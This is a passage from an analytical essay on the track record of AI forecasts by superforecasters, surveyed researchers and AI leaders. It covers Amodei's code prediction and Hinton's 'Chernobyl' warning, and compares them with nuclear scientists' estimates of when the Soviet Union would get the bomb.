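XPT could have missed a weak correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, about as strong as the one Mellers and colleagues found between intelligence and accuracy, and half the variation in people's scores is due to luck. The measured correlation would be only about 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5), and a study of 169 people would miss it more often than not. But a correlation that weak would be little help in choosing between two advisers.

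The short-run questions also had little to do with what the two sides disagreed about. According to Astral Codex Ten, the groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by 2030. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1 percent, still well below the experts' figure. Even assuming AGI, superforecasters mostly doubted that it would kill everyone, and results on mathematics tests cannot show whether they are right.

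A more relevant question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the two groups will have given it nearly the same probability, 91 and 99 percent. Survival until 2100 would tell us even less about which group's extinction forecast was better.

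### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both expected far too little progress on tests such as MATH. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying that the true results lay in "the far right tail" of the forecasts, meaning they were higher than almost anything the forecasters had thought plausible.

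By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' probabilities matched the results better, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Both groups could see how wrong the first forecasts had been, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have better understood why the scores had jumped, but one better year on a few tests could also be luck.

In McCluskey's account of XPT, many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, which may be why they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Expecting the future to resemble similar past cases is usually good forecasting practice, but it misleads people when a technology starts improving faster.

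The website AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Although 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, only about 15 percent of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

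These mostly junior enthusiasts forecast the benchmarks quite well.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
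| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks because many respondents probably knew that OpenAI's new model o3 had raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent around the time the survey opened. They still had to judge how much further the score would rise, and they were almost exactly right.

As in XPT, forecasters' beliefs about the distant future had little relation to their accuracy. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the survey. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three speakers Sanders invited to the Senate, came third. Her ranking doesn't prove her policy advice is good, but few people who advise governments on AI have any public score.

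### What published researchers expect

The AI Impacts surveys go to people who have published at the leading conferences, so they come closer to sampling AI researchers as a group than XPT or the AI Digest survey, neither of which set out to do so. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about seven years later and concluded that the group had judged the pace of progress "just right". By then AI could write high-school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

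Later groups were too cautious. In mid-2022, researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a reward of a million dollars each, until about 2054.

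In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Mathematicians may need several years to check the proof, but OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, so the forecast of 2054 already looks far too late.

Researchers' dates also depend heavily on how the surveys word the question. In the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median date was 2047. They asked others when machines would do so in every occupation, and the median was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first.

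Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the time employers need to deploy the machines doesn't explain the gap. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* suggested that the researchers hadn't thought very carefully, or that they had in mind jobs such as priest, where people may always prefer a human. The first explanation seems more likely, because the survey's instructions were to ignore advantages that come simply from being human. Picturing a whole job may also remind people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about tasks.

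The answers have also been unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Someone telling Congress what AI researchers expect could choose among these dates to support very different policies.

Reporting only the median can also hide the chance of an earlier date, which matters most to a legislature. The same commenter pointed out that the researchers gave a 25 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2032. A senator who heard only the median, 2047, might put off preparing for something that could happen within nine years.

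### Todd's comparison of 18 months of forecasts

Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he revisited the article and compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that the experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

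Many of his examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its members as leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. An average for the panel's experts therefore covers more than AI researchers, and good forecasts by its economists could hide poor ones by its scientists, or the reverse.

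Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, again higher than most. AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Most panellists also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked reasonable in October.

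The panel's FrontierMath forecasts look worse when compared with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025. Most of the panel later forecast less than 32 percent for a date one year after that. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but the newsletter readers who answered the AI Digest survey seem to have forecast this benchmark better than a panel chosen for its eminence. Following the benchmarks closely may have helped more than seniority did.

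Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark gains as additive when they were closer to multiplicative. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10 percent two years after the start, while doubling the score each time gives 32 percent. Doubling has to stop before 100 percent, but it can be a much better guide in the early stages.

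### How far to trust the comparison

Todd did not calculate Brier scores for the groups. For his own formal forecasts, he checked whether each result fell inside the range he had given. Three of the five did, and the other two were much higher than he expected. This is a fair check on his confidence, but it doesn't measure how much better one group was than another, so it can't provide a likelihood ratio for being an AI researcher.

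Todd also wrote about several forecasts in October, although they run to the end of December. This timing makes cautious forecasts look worse than they may turn out to be. When AI completed three-hour tasks in April, a forecast of three hours by December was already too low, but nobody could call a forecast of 20 hours too high until the year was over. Todd allows for this in one case, saying that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies might prove too optimistic.

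The examples are also not independent. Better models raise scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, so a forecaster who is wrong about the overall pace will be wrong on nearly every question. If progress had returned to its earlier rate in 2025, the most cautious forecasters might have looked best on the same questions. Although eighteen months of rapid progress is good evidence that most people underestimated this period, it is weak evidence that they will be too cautious in the next one.

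Company leaders' forecasting record is harder to compare with the others. Panellists answer questions that someone else has written, whereas leaders choose what to predict, when and how precisely, and a reviewer then chooses which of their remarks to count. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. He calls this only slightly too optimistic, but it means that some things took three times as long as expected. Such a delay hardly matters to a university planning courses for 2035, but it could matter a great deal to a Congress deciding whether it has time to hold hearings before it passes a law.

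### Capability, impact and conduct

Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated AI, but they underestimated it more often. "AI Digest" here refers to AI Digest's 2025 survey.

| Kind of forecast | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mathematics (XPT, AI Impacts, LEAP); programming (LEAP); Cybench and OSWorld (AI Digest) | The 2016 milestones overall (AI Impacts); RE-Bench and FrontierMath (AI Digest) | SWE-Bench Verified (AI Digest) |
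| Impact | Revenue (AI Digest, LEAP); use of AI at work (LEAP) | Effects on GDP and employment (LEAP) | Public concern about AI (AI Digest) |

The largest errors about impact concerned revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, which means revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. Many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

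Forecasters underestimated AI revenue again the following year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast AI progress, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

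These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the AI community consistently overestimates the technology's real-world impact. But revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce, and a company can spend heavily on AI before working out how to use it. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. On this evidence, companies' spending on AI is growing much faster than AI's effect on the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

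The AI Digest respondents did overestimate how quickly the public would start to worry. They predicted 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. This may be because people who think about AI every day forget how little others think about it.

Very few of the questions tested forecasts of what people and organizations would do about AI. The closest were four questions in the AI Digest survey on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. These ratings depend both on what the models can do and on what OpenAI is willing to admit.

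The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise the rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. Respondents also gave a 40 percent chance for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework before the year ended.

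Some capability forecasts also depended on beliefs about how companies would behave. Many respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The companies published them anyway, and the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks this was one of two main causes of the error, along with respondents' failure to extend existing trends. It had only a few dozen written explanations to go on, but they show how someone who understands the technology can still get a capability forecast wrong by misjudging what a company will do.

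A similar case in XPT was the cost of training the largest model, which depends partly on how much companies decide to spend. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million by 2024, but Astral Codex Ten cites a 2023 leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

None of these scored questions were about whether a company would pause training, whether its rivals would follow, or whether a government would pass a law to make them. Yet a senator has to answer such questions before accepting Hinton's advice to slow down. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The organisers could easily add questions about pauses and laws, and within two years Congress would have some evidence of whether AI researchers predict them better than diplomats or economists.

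## Predictions by individual AI leaders that have come due

A senator who doesn't want to wait two years for such a tournament can look at what individual AI leaders have already predicted. A prediction is a fair test if a named technical leader made it on a known date, the claim was specific enough to check, and the outcome is now known. Few famous predictions meet all these conditions. Altman's forecast about AI agents was vague and LeCun's main forecast has no deadline, but people cite both so often that they need discussion.

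### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Several websites collect predictions about AI, but they are much more useful for finding claims than for judging the people who made them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so a scientist who got nine out of ten right would appear there only for the one that failed.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes. By September 2026 its editors had settled five of their 11 forecasts and marked one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They credit this forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, but he had only put the chance at 16 percent or more, which is hardly a prediction that it would happen. The Archive's compilers similarly treat a 2016 remark by Mark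 Zuckerberg as a failed forecast, although he was describing his company's goals.

Published predictions are also a biased sample. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged 12 predictions about that year and found only one clearly correct. It came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. Most of the other predictions overstated what AI would do, whereas the groups surveyed mostly expected too little. Taylor points out that people who expect AI to impress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

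Suppose ten experts each predict when a milestone will arrive, with the first expecting it in one year, the second in two, and so on up to ten, and only the three with the shortest forecasts publish them. If the milestone arrives after five years, every published forecast will have been too early, even though half of the experts predicted a date that was too late.

Marking a forecast "false" also doesn't show how far off it was. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, his forecast was about nine months too early, and the typical researcher's forecast in the AI Impacts survey was decades too late.

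The lists are most useful when they include predictions that people have forgotten. Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast about computing power has held up well, but in a 1988 quote in the Archive, he was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Anyone who remembers only the later forecast gives him too much credit.

### Simon and Minsky

The oldest cases come from the founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who later shared a Turing Award, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another Turing Award winner, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

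These were errors about capability rather than adoption, since no machine in 1985 could do every job. Simon won a Nobel prize in economics and probably knew more about how organisations behave than most AI researchers do, but that knowledge couldn't help him when the machines lacked the predicted abilities.

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton's best-known mistake is harder to classify. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years.

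The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew 17 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute quoted in AI Forecast Ledger. In February 2025 the institute projected that their number would grow by another 26 percent by 2055 and that there would still be too few radiologists.

The Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is a good reason to reject his advice, but it doesn't measure how well software performs, which is what he forecast. A direct test would give software and radiologists the same scans and compare their readings with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. The testers would also have to decide what "better than radiologists" means, because reading one kind of image is only part of a radiologist's job.

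The shortage is some indirect evidence that software couldn't do a radiologist's whole job. Hospitals that couldn't fill their posts had a strong reason to use software instead, but they kept looking for radiologists. Regulations and the fear of lawsuits may also have held them back.

Even if Hinton had been right about the software, his advice to stop training radiologists would have been risky. A doctor who began training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, so stopping made sense only if hospitals would need far fewer radiologists by then. That depended on how quickly hospitals adopted the software, what patients and insurers would accept, and whether cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton would have learned little about any of this from his research on neural networks.

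### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025 Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

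He expected programmers to go on deciding what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive for as long as it was bad at those things. So he wasn't predicting that 90 percent of them would lose their jobs within six months. But he didn't say whose code he meant, and whether his prediction came true depends heavily on that.

For the software industry as a whole, the forecast failed badly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites a third-quarter 2025 survey by the software company BairesDev of 1,129 senior developers and 50 project managers in 63 countries. About 48 percent said that between 10 and 50 percent of their code was AI-assisted. The average was 23.5 percent, and "AI-assisted" is a looser standard than "AI-written." The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot,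 Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F, but a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence.

For some small companies, however, the forecast may already have been true when he made it. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of its winter 2025 startups.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, charitably takes the forecast to be about Anthropic. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. AI's share for the whole company was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if the count includes useful code that engineers never merge, such as a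 script they run once.

The following June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some lines not credited to Claude come from other automatic tools. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, people wrote 9 and other tools produced 9. Claude would then have written 90 percent (82 of 91) of the lines that a person might otherwise have had to write.

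Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had still written a fifth of that code, the typical engineer would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, when engineers wrote nearly everything themselves. That is hard to believe, given that one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months.

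The table shows how the answer to whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on which code is counted and how much delay is allowed. Six months is Amodei's deadline, and eighteen months is the longest delay in Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' forecasts.

| Whose code | AI's share | 6 months (September 2025) | 12 months (March 2026) | 18 months (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Y Combinator's winter 2025 startups | at least 95% | Right | Right | Right |
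| The most automated teams at Anthropic | about 90% in October 2025 | Right or nearly right | Right | Right |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025; at least 90% by mid-2026, on its leaders' estimates | Uncertain | Probably right | Right, if the leaders' estimates are |
| Code merged at Anthropic | about 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Wrong | Probably wrong | Uncertain |
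| Developers in general | about 24% "AI-assisted" in late 2025 | Wrong | Almost certainly wrong | No comparable figure |

For merged code at Anthropic, the last verdict depends on what happened after May 2026. Claude's share had risen from about 50 to 80 percent in seven months. If it kept gaining the same number of points per month, it would have reached 90 percent around the end of July, almost 17 months after Amodei's forecast and within Todd's 18 months. But progress of this sort often slows as it nears 100 percent. The share that Claude did not write had fallen from 50 to 20 percent. If it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would have taken five more months to reach 10 percent. Amodei's forecast would then have come true after nearly 20 months, just outside Todd's 18.

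Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood suggests reading "three to six months" as about a 65 percent chance within six months. Whether that was a better forecast than a sceptic's 20 percent depends on what he meant by "the code". If he meant merged code, his Brier score is 0.42 and the sceptic's is 0.04 (lower is better). If he meant only the code of the most automated teams, and they reached 90 percent in time, his score is 0.12 and the sceptic's is 0.64.

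Zuckerberg worded a similar forecast more carefully in 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain AI projects inside Meta, not counting autocomplete. Meta could settle whether he was right by publishing the share of that code that AI wrote.

The figures from autumn 2025 also give a rough idea of why Amodei's prediction was wrong. AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, while developers elsewhere, who could buy much the same tools, reported about a quarter. That gap looks like slow adoption, but the gap between Anthropic's half and the predicted 90 percent looks more like a limit on what the models could do, because few companies were probably keener to use Claude than Anthropic. This split is only approximate because the surveys measured different things.

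Even if the forecast had been correct, a senator could have learned little from it about jobs or output. Taylor calls it false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is the wrong measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that AI may need more lines to do the same thing, and that people may use it for minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, producing code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day adds 900 such lines from an AI, the AI writes 90 percent of the code and the number of lines rises tenfold, but the day's work is worth only 1.45 to 2.8 times as much as before.

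Amodei's later statements are also evidence about his judgement. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research found this reluctance to admit a mistake more worrying than the mistake itself, and asked Anthropic to publish a properly defined figure. The June 2026 report did so, and a footnote explains that the higher figures from the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code.

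Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for someone who has been forecasting since 2017, but almost any error in a forecast for the next six months would fall within it.

### Musk and Altman on 2025

In 2024 Musk wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor judges this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to grade. At the end of 2025 the best systems could solve mathematics problems that most people couldn't begin, yet they failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Musk's error was about capability, and his use of "probably" makes it slightly less serious.

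Musk then moved the date. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". The deadline for that forecast is the end of 2026, and he expressed no doubt about meeting it, unlike in his earlier forecast.

Altman's forecast was mainly about adoption. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. That verdict is too simple, because he said only that it might happen and didn't define joining the workforce.

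Some evidence from the software industry supports him. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. But Anthropic sells AI agents and is an unusually enthusiastic user of them. In the wider economy, AI had no large effect on output or employment even by late 2026. A company that had planned for agents to transform most office work in 2025 would have been too early.

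### LeCun on the limits of language models

Critics have more often accused LeCun of expecting too little from AI. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because people don't write such things down. Within about a year, chatbots could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

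LeCun can reply that people had discussed his example online, where a model could have picked up the answer. This is easy to test by changing the objects and the movements. If a model trained only on text still answers correctly, the information must have been in the text. He can also reply that a correct sentence doesn't show any grasp of the physical world. This reply is stronger, since a robot that has to clear the table needs more than the right sentence, but it defends a different claim from the one he made in 2022.

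LeCun's broader claim, that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, has no deadline. The closest he comes to giving one is a forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, which AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending. If AI reached that level sooner, people could still argue about whether a language model had done it, because developers now add reinforcement learning and tools to the original design. LeCun would need to say in advance which systems count as language models. For now, he looks too pessimistic about at least one specific ability, and his main forecast remains untested.

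### Forecasters with different technical records

If technical skill improves forecasts of AI capabilities, people who have built AI systems should forecast better than people who haven't. Paul Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad allow a small comparison. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning language models and helped develop the method of training them on human feedback. Yudkowsky has written about advanced AI since the 1990s but has not built a major AI system.

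In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, an estimate he made after looking at past problems. He put the chance of a gold medal, which doesn't require solving every problem, at 8 percent. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. In 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

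They had left unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. The Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano on the confusion. Gemini met both deadlines, so the difference didn't matter.

Both men scored poorly because they had given the result a low probability. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's, if he meant exactly 16 percent, is 0.71. But Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. A listener who had thought the two equally likely to understand the pace of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Christiano had agreed in advance to concede one "bit" of credit if he lost, which means one doubling of the odds.

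Christiano had also said that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent. Leaders seldom say in advance how being wrong would change their estimates, and doing so makes it easier to learn from Christiano even when he is wrong.

One good forecast isn't enough to show that Yudkowsky is reliable. In a 2001 passage quoted in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, he guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This error was much larger than Christiano's.

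Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI rather than on building its models. His best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, underestimated revenue, but its main capability forecasts are not due yet. The original version gave a rough median of 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, faster and more cheaply. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast "on track", which describes only the trend so far. By the end of 2025 one of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, had come to expect slower progress, with a median of May 2031 for a similar milestone.

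A 2025 prediction by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, was arguably more successful. He said that by the middle of 2026 models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, managed tasks that take people 12 hours. That figure comes from METR, whose main measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. At an 80 percent success rate, models in April could manage tasks that take people about three hours, so the forecast was premature for employers who needed dependable work.

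Technical researchers have been too cautious on the same measure. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected the length of tasks that models could handle to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows about eightfold in a year, compared with a little over fourfold at the rate Greenblatt expected. His forecast covers more than another year, so growth could still slow towards the rate he expected.

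These cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio for technical skill, and people remember them partly because the forecasts were surprising. The cases don't show a large advantage for builders. Only one question got a numerical answer from both a builder and a non-builder, and the non-builder's answer was closer.

### Hinton's forecast of an AI "Chernobyl"

In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he meant an AI-based attack on electricity generation that causes a massive power failure, or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He compared the summer's break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a warning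 before the real disaster. His prediction can be checked by the end of 2027.

Hinton's forecast is open until 31 December 2027. It has a deadline and two concrete examples, which is more than most warnings about AI offer, but people could still disagree about the result. The Hungarian news site 444 describes the power failure as worldwide, while Mediafax calls it only "massive". A blackout that hit ten million people in one country would fit Mediafax's description but not 444's. Hinton also didn't say whether an attack by criminals using AI as a tool would count, or only one by AI agents acting without anyone telling them to.

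Like his remark about radiologists, the forecast depends partly on things outside his field, such as how well power companies and banks defend themselves and whether anyone will order such an attack. He added that a disaster might finally make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice, which is a forecast about how leaders will behave. A senator who wants to check these forecasts later could ask him now how likely he thinks they are and how large a blackout would have to be for the first to count as correct.

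## What happened when nuclear scientists advised on strategy

Most advice from AI researchers will take much longer to judge than Hinton's forecast of an AI "Chernobyl". The scientists who built the first atomic bombs also advised governments about a dangerous new technology, and the results have been known for decades. They were among the most successful researchers of their time, and they often wrote down what they expected to happen and by when.

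### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

After Hiroshima, American planners wanted to know how long the United States would be the only country with atomic weapons. The monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Most forecasters got this wrong. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that their question was nevertheless much easier than when AGI will arrive, because it concerned one rival and a device they already knew how to build.

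Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago made the closest estimate in the table. In June 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, they told the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the project, expected the Soviets to take far longer. The other estimates in the table come from Gordin's history.

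| Forecaster | Date | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years after the first demonstration | at most about a year too early |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 3 to 6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too late |
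| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | "perhaps two years" | under 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | about 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years | nearly 3 years too late |
| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | about 4 years | about 3 years too late |

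These forecasts were only partly technical, because the date of the first Soviet bomb depended both on how hard a bomb was to make and on what Stalin would sacrifice to get one.

The physicists' careers helped them with part of this. Many had met the leading Soviet nuclear physicists between the wars and thought them as able as their own colleagues, while Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers. A later RAND study of Soviet papers, described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, supports the physicists, finding that by 1940 Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's. Franck and colleagues also reasoned well about uranium. Western countries controlled the largest known deposits, but the Chicago scientists thought it unsafe to assume that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land had no large reserves of its own.

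Groves knew more secrets than any of them. He had secretly bought 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and the shortage did slow the Soviet project. According to War on the Rocks, one of his specialist advisers, an industrialist named Rafferty, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one of the huge plants that had produced material for the American bombs. That may have been a fair estimate for the plant, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which comes from reactors. In June 1948 Groves still said the Soviets would have needed a decade even with the complete blueprints. With help from spies inside his project, they tested a bomb 14 months later.

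Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates, which were less accurate. Groves's information about uranium was true and important, but it led him to overrate one obstacle.

Gordin gives the physicists less credit than the table might suggest. The obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, delayed the Soviets most. But Groves and the others had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to overcome them. Stalin could not use terror to speed up the physics, so estimates based on the physics were the closest. Gordin's explanation seems a little unfair to Bethe and Seitz, who had also considered each country's motives, industry and access to uranium.

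By 1948 technical distinction made little difference to forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Compton, who had won a Nobel prize and directed the Chicago laboratory, gave about the same date as Laurence, a journalist, and added that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. In April 1948 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the American bomb, wrote that they would not have one "for a long time to come". They tested one 16 months later, and he eventually called his forecast "a bad guess".

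### A demonstration, or world government

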